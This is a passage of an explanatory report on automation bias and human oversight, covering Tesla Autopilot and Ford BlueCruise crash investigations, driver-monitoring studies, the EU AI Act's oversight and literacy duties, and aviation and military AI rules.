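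The other crashes had more to do with how the car behaved. In 145 of them, the car lost its grip, typically on a wet road. In 111, the driver seems to have accidentally cancelled Autosteer by turning the wheel a little too hard, while the cruise control kept the car at speed. NHTSA studied 55 of these closely, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the car stopped steering. The monitoring may have made this automation surprise more likely, since it required drivers to pull on the wheel and a slightly stronger pull switched off the steering. The rival systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed by themselves.

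The investigation gives much better evidence that the monitoring did not keep these drivers attentive than that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving. It does not show the latter, because people who look at their phones also crash cars with no automation, and NHTSA did not count the times when Autopilot prevented a crash. Tesla also learns mostly of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police report.

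### Did the recall work?

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, conceding that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes that Tesla made:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, after which turning the wheel too hard cancels the cruise control as well as the steering, so that the car slows noticeably
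- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger alerts, and on two models a higher position on the screen

The new software reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8% (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). No training programme could reach that share of drivers. But the update does not necessarily make supervision safer, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on the same day it closed the investigation.

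NHTSA had several reasons to doubt the remedy. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. Owners of recalled cars had to turn on the single-pull option in a menu, and they could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that Tesla had released other updates for related problems outside the recall. NHTSA also knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy.

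| Type of crash | Before the recall | In cars with the remedy, to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The mix of crash types is almost the same in both columns, so the remedy does not seem to have removed any one type. But 20 crashes are too few to show much, and a remedy that prevented half the crashes of each type would leave the mix unchanged.

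The totals, on the other hand, can overstate the improvement. NHTSA counted 216 such crashes between August 2022 and August 2023, about 17 a month, and the 20 later ones work out to between four and five a month. The later count was preliminary, covered only cars that already had the update, and may have missed late reports. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) describes a separate federal inquiry into crash reports that Tesla submitted several months late.

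To settle the question, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the remedy. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published a conclusion. NHTSA has shifted some of its focus to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires the driver's full attention. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of that system in March 2026 to the stage that typically precedes a recall, and the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

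It's hard to judge the remedy from individual crashes since the recall. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri interstate at 73 mph in April 2025 and hit a guardrail. Tesla had to report the crash because driver assistance was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it, but the company blacked out the account of what happened. The public can't tell whether the driver looked away, the system steered badly or she had already taken over.

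Tesla could have produced better evidence by first sending the update to a random half of the cars and waiting a year. At the earlier rate, the other half would have had about 108 relevant crashes. If the update prevented a third of such crashes, the updated half would have had about 72, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

### Ford's camera and two fatal crashes

Drivers can still get past a camera that watches their eyes, although it should be harder to get past than a sensor in the wheel. Two crashes in early 2024 show how. Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which hit stationary vehicles while travelling at over 70 mph at night. Three people died. The cars recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

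In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen. Ford's software started a timer each time the driver looked away, but even a brief glance at the road reset it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes this flaw. Suppose the alert sounds after five seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks away for four seconds and then glances up for half a second will see the road 11% of the time and never hear the alert. Software that added up the time she spent looking away over the past minute would catch this.

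In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using her phone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something held in the same line of sight, so she could have used a phone there without setting off an alert. She was also impaired and driving 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. Ford, in a statement quoted by Shepardson, pointed to the impairment and said it would seriously consider the board's recommendations.

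In both cases, a driver just ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. So the hazards were visible to someone who was looking. The NTSB found that Ford's automatic emergency braking probably couldn't handle a stationary vehicle when the car was traveling at highway speed in the dark. But investigators see only the cases in which monitoring failed, so we can't infer from two crashes how many others the camera prevented.

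### What the alerts teach

Drivers who take no course still learn from the car, and what they learn depends on which behavior its alerts reward. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, ran studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed new users of partial automation for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two of these studies.

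In one study, 14 people who had never used a partial automation system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024) reports that the drivers responded to these warnings in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

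Over the month, the number of warnings rose each week while the number that escalated fell, according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*. The drivers also spent more of the time around each alert disengaged from driving. They seem to have learned to answer the alert quickly and then go back to what they were doing, so the fall in escalations doesn't necessarily show that the alerts were working.

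Drivers learned this partly from the sensor's errors. Electronics360 reports that about half the warnings came when the driver had one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. A driver holding the wheel may not be watching the road, but one who is watching and still gets a warning will reasonably conclude that she can satisfy the system by nudging the wheel, whether or not she is paying attention.

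The other study followed 29 people for a month as they drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which also steers and controls speed. Three groups in turn used different versions of the system, one of which had improved attention reminders, according to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*. The group with those reminders was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start, while the other two became more distracted in the second half of the month. The better reminders evidently did not solve the problem, but with such small groups, the researchers could not say whether the software caused the differences. The study's own report, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggests that the third group may have driven more on roads where the system works well.

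An earlier study from the same researchers suggests that automatic steering is what leads drivers to disengage. PropertyCasualty360's *partial automation causes drivers to let focus slip* (2020) reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist. Yet IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* found that drivers of the same Volvo were less likely to be disengaged with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually. A driver who has to steer must keep looking at the road. Part of the difference may also come from where people used each feature, since they may save automatic steering for long, easy stretches.

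### Names and short lessons

A product's name may be the only thing a new driver has heard about it. NHTSA argues that the name "Autopilot" suggests the car does not need a driver, whereas rivals use words such as "assist" or "team". Critics make the same complaint about "Full Self-Driving". According to Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Tesla replies that it has repeatedly told drivers the car cannot drive itself.

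NHTSA's view is plausible, but it is a judgement, not an experimental result. A modest name is not enough, since the Volvo drivers' system was called Pilot *Assist*. To measure a name's effect, researchers could give everyone the same description of a system but vary its name, then ask what the car would do as it approached a stopped truck. They would also need to watch people drive, because what people believe about an aid is a poor guide to how they use it.

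Tesla already gives drivers plain warnings, so a short lesson would probably need to include failures, as the Berlin training did. It could use a simulator in which the car does not brake for a stopped truck and a firm nudge of the wheel cancels the automatic steering. The effect would also have to last, because a driver may not meet a truck her car fails to detect for years. In the IIHS studies, drivers' behavior was still changing after two weeks. A useful trial would give the lesson to a random half of new owners and use the cars' cameras to compare where the two groups looked over the following year.

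### What monitoring can and cannot do

Design can protect untrained drivers to a fair extent, but monitoring alone cannot. Suppose a perfect monitor limited every glance away from the road to two seconds. By a rough estimate from NHTSA's figures, a driver who looked away just as a hazard appeared would still have at least three seconds to brake or steer in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), less than three seconds in another 42, and possibly none in the remaining eight. This assumes that she understands what she sees as soon as she looks up, which the monitor cannot check.

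Watching the driver's eyes also helps less with the other 256 crashes, over half the total. A driver can be looking straight ahead when the car slides on a wet road, or when she turns off the automatic steering without knowing it. Changes to the car would help more here, and they work whether or not the driver has been trained. Examples include steering that resumes after a nudge and software that can't be turned on where it handles the road badly. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting drivers turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

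When a driver ignores every alert, the car has to act by itself. A Tesla slows down, which is probably better than continuing at 70 mph with nobody watching. But a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes the same kind of hazard that the two Fords hit.

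## What do regulators require, and does it match the evidence?

The US road-safety regulator judged Tesla's driver monitoring after people had died. Other regulators are writing AI rules that apply before a system goes into use. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages.

The Act divides most duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. If a company sells a hospital a deterioration alert, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The nurse who watches the alert carries out what the Act calls human oversight.

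### Duties on designers

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much
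- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to adopt, or do both.

Oversight must also reduce the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the system's intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. If the instructions tell a nurse to check a suggested diagnosis and she accepts it without reading it, that might well count as misuse. Her oversight can't protect the patient if she doesn't exercise it, so the provider needs a measure that does not depend on her vigilance, such as software that gives no assessment when the readings are old.

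Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as images of their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border control where this would be disproportionate. The pairs in Skitka's experiment did no better than individuals, but they shared one aid and did not check separately. If two people each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only 4% of them. The true figure is likely to be higher, because they will probably look at the same photographs after the same software has suggested a match.

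### Duties on employers

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text, confirms that the amendments of July 2026 did not change the wording on overseers.

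The duty to support overseers may matter as much as the duty to train them. Competing tasks make complacency more likely, so a hospital that installs an alert and then cuts nurses will find it hard to argue that it has supported the nurses who remain.

Article 4 of the Act covers all AI systems, including chatbots. Providers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that they now only have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

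The change came from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble argues that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that employers need no standardised course or certificate. It recommends that they keep records, evaluate their training and repeat it when systems change, and warns that poor literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care if someone is harmed.

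The think tank interface argues that the new wording still does not define AI literacy well enough for an employer to act on. It also points out that deployers of high-risk systems must still train the staff who operate those systems.

The softer wording probably makes little difference to automation bias. The European Commission had already advised that the old wording did not require employers to measure what their staff knew. The evidence that general AI education keeps people from following wrong advice is also weak, because neither the trial in Pakistan nor the West Point comparison could isolate the effect of that education.

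### Dates and exemptions

The Omnibus also postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (softer wording since July 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

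In late 2026, employers therefore have to support AI literacy but do not yet have to appoint trained overseers. A system already in use when the high-risk duties start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs an alert in July 2028 could run it for years without having to meet Article 14 or Article 26.

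The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger. The preamble excludes software meant solely for convenience, efficiency or assistance to the user. People can come to depend on such software for their safety even if the provider never intended it. However, the definition still covers a component whose failure would endanger someone.

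These duties do not cover several of the operators in earlier sections. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a weapon such as Patriot. Someone driving her own car for private purposes is not a deployer. Aircraft are exempt from most of the Act, but when the EU writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's design requirements, including Article 14.

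### Aviation

Aviation already has a certification rule on flight-crew error, numbered 25.1302. Machine learning adds a difficulty because its behaviour depends on the data used to develop it, so engineers cannot fully specify that behaviour in advance as they do with conventional software. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes how it plans to deal with this. It sorts AI by the role left to the person:

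| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, in cooperation with the person | Oversees it |
| 3 | Operates by itself | Intervenes little or not at all |

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and said it expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 (human-AI teaming), according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation. It also extended its draft guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

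In some respects, EASA's approach fits the research better than the AI Act does. EASA recognises that people may trust a system too little as well as too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask an applicant whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. If regulators had asked Boeing that question before approving the 737 MAX, they might have asked for a test of pilots' reactions with all the warnings sounding at once.

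EASA's treatment of software tools is more questionable. The agency suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and an engineer checks every output. If she catches 95% of the errors, 5 wrong outputs in 10,000 get through. If months of correct outputs make her less careful and she catches only half, 50 get through, even though on paper she still verifies everything. A regulator that accepts human checking in place of qualification would therefore need evidence of how reliably people keep catching errors over time.

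### Military commitments

States have made looser promises about military AI. Kahn and colleagues quote the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Those countries agree that they should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to judge when to use it and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

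The Declaration is not legally binding, but following it could have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Testers already knew that the computer could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the crews' training did not cover this. For a promise to teach a system's limits to be useful, the people who find those limits have to tell the trainers.

In the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, a provisional text from May 2025 would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting automation bias requires observing how people respond to wrong outputs, so this wording comes closest to requiring measurement. But the "or" would probably let a state only mitigate the bias.

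### Comparing the rules with the experiments

The experiments suggest three things a regulator might ask for.

| Rule | Practice with the AI's failures | Tests of how people handle wrong outputs | Measurement of people's behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Article 26 | Training required, content left open | Not specified | Monitoring of the system, but not expressly of its overseers |
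| Article 4 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| EASA's questions for applicants | Asks about training in general | Asks for evidence from abnormal conditions and whether the human role is realistic | Asks how misuse will be found |
| Political Declaration | Training in capabilities and limits | Not specified | Not specified |
| UN provisional text | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by "detect" |

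None of these rules expressly requires operators to experience a failure in training. An employer could try to satisfy any of them with information alone. In the Berlin experiments, however, a warning alone worked much less well than exposure to missed alarms. Article 26 does require the "necessary" training, and a court or inspector could decide that a lecture is not enough for people who have to catch silent failures.

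A system's accuracy doesn't measure how well people oversee it. A provider can show that its software reads 95% of scans correctly without knowing how radiologists respond to the 5% it misreads, and even experienced readers did badly on such cases in the mammography experiment. To find out whether people can oversee a system "effectively", as Article 14 requires, a provider has to show them some wrong outputs and count how many they catch.

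The Act requires monitoring after deployment, but a hospital could monitor its alert closely and still learn little about how well its nurses judge the alert's suggestions. Logs might show that nurses accept 85% of the suggestions, but not whether they reject the right ones. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If a radiologist using AI support missed a cancer, it might not be found until the next screening two years later. A hospital that had kept its logs for only six months could not then check what the software had marked. However, the Act also requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which for screening should be much longer.

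Most of the rules, including Article 14, the Political Declaration and the UN text, mention automation bias but not the rejection of sound advice, which Kahn and colleagues consider potentially just as harmful. An inspector who counted only the times operators followed wrong advice would prefer operator B in the earlier example to operator A, even though A made fewer mistakes overall.

### Flexible wording and the duty to be "aware"

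Regulators have good reason not to prescribe methods, since judging before seeing the AI's answer may suit a radiologist but not an air-defence crew. Research also hasn't settled which methods work best or how long their effects last, so a detailed rule could make a poor method compulsory. In 2019, for example, a legislator might reasonably have required an explanation with every AI recommendation, before experiments showed that explanations can backfire.

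Flexible wording is a problem when an organisation can comply without changing what anybody does. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a provider might claim that a paragraph in the manual or a permanent notice on the screen does this. Such notices can fail, as Skitka's "Verify" label did, but they appeal to companies preparing for an inspection because they are easy to document.

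A defender of Article 14 could answer that awareness is only one item on its list and that the provider must still make effective oversight possible. How demanding this requirement is will depend largely on the technical standards that providers use to show compliance. The delay in preparing those standards is one of the Omnibus's stated reasons for amending the Act, so there is still time to include tests of people as well as software.

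A regulator could let providers choose their own display and training, then ask them to show what share of the system's errors typical users catch and what share of its right answers they reject. Individual hospitals are usually too small to test this alone. If nine of a hospital's 12 radiologists catch a planted error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. If a provider pooled 300 radiologists from 25 hospitals and also found a rate of 75%, it could narrow the range to about 70% to 80%. This suggests that providers should have the main duty to test, while deployers check that their own staff have had the same training as the users in the test.
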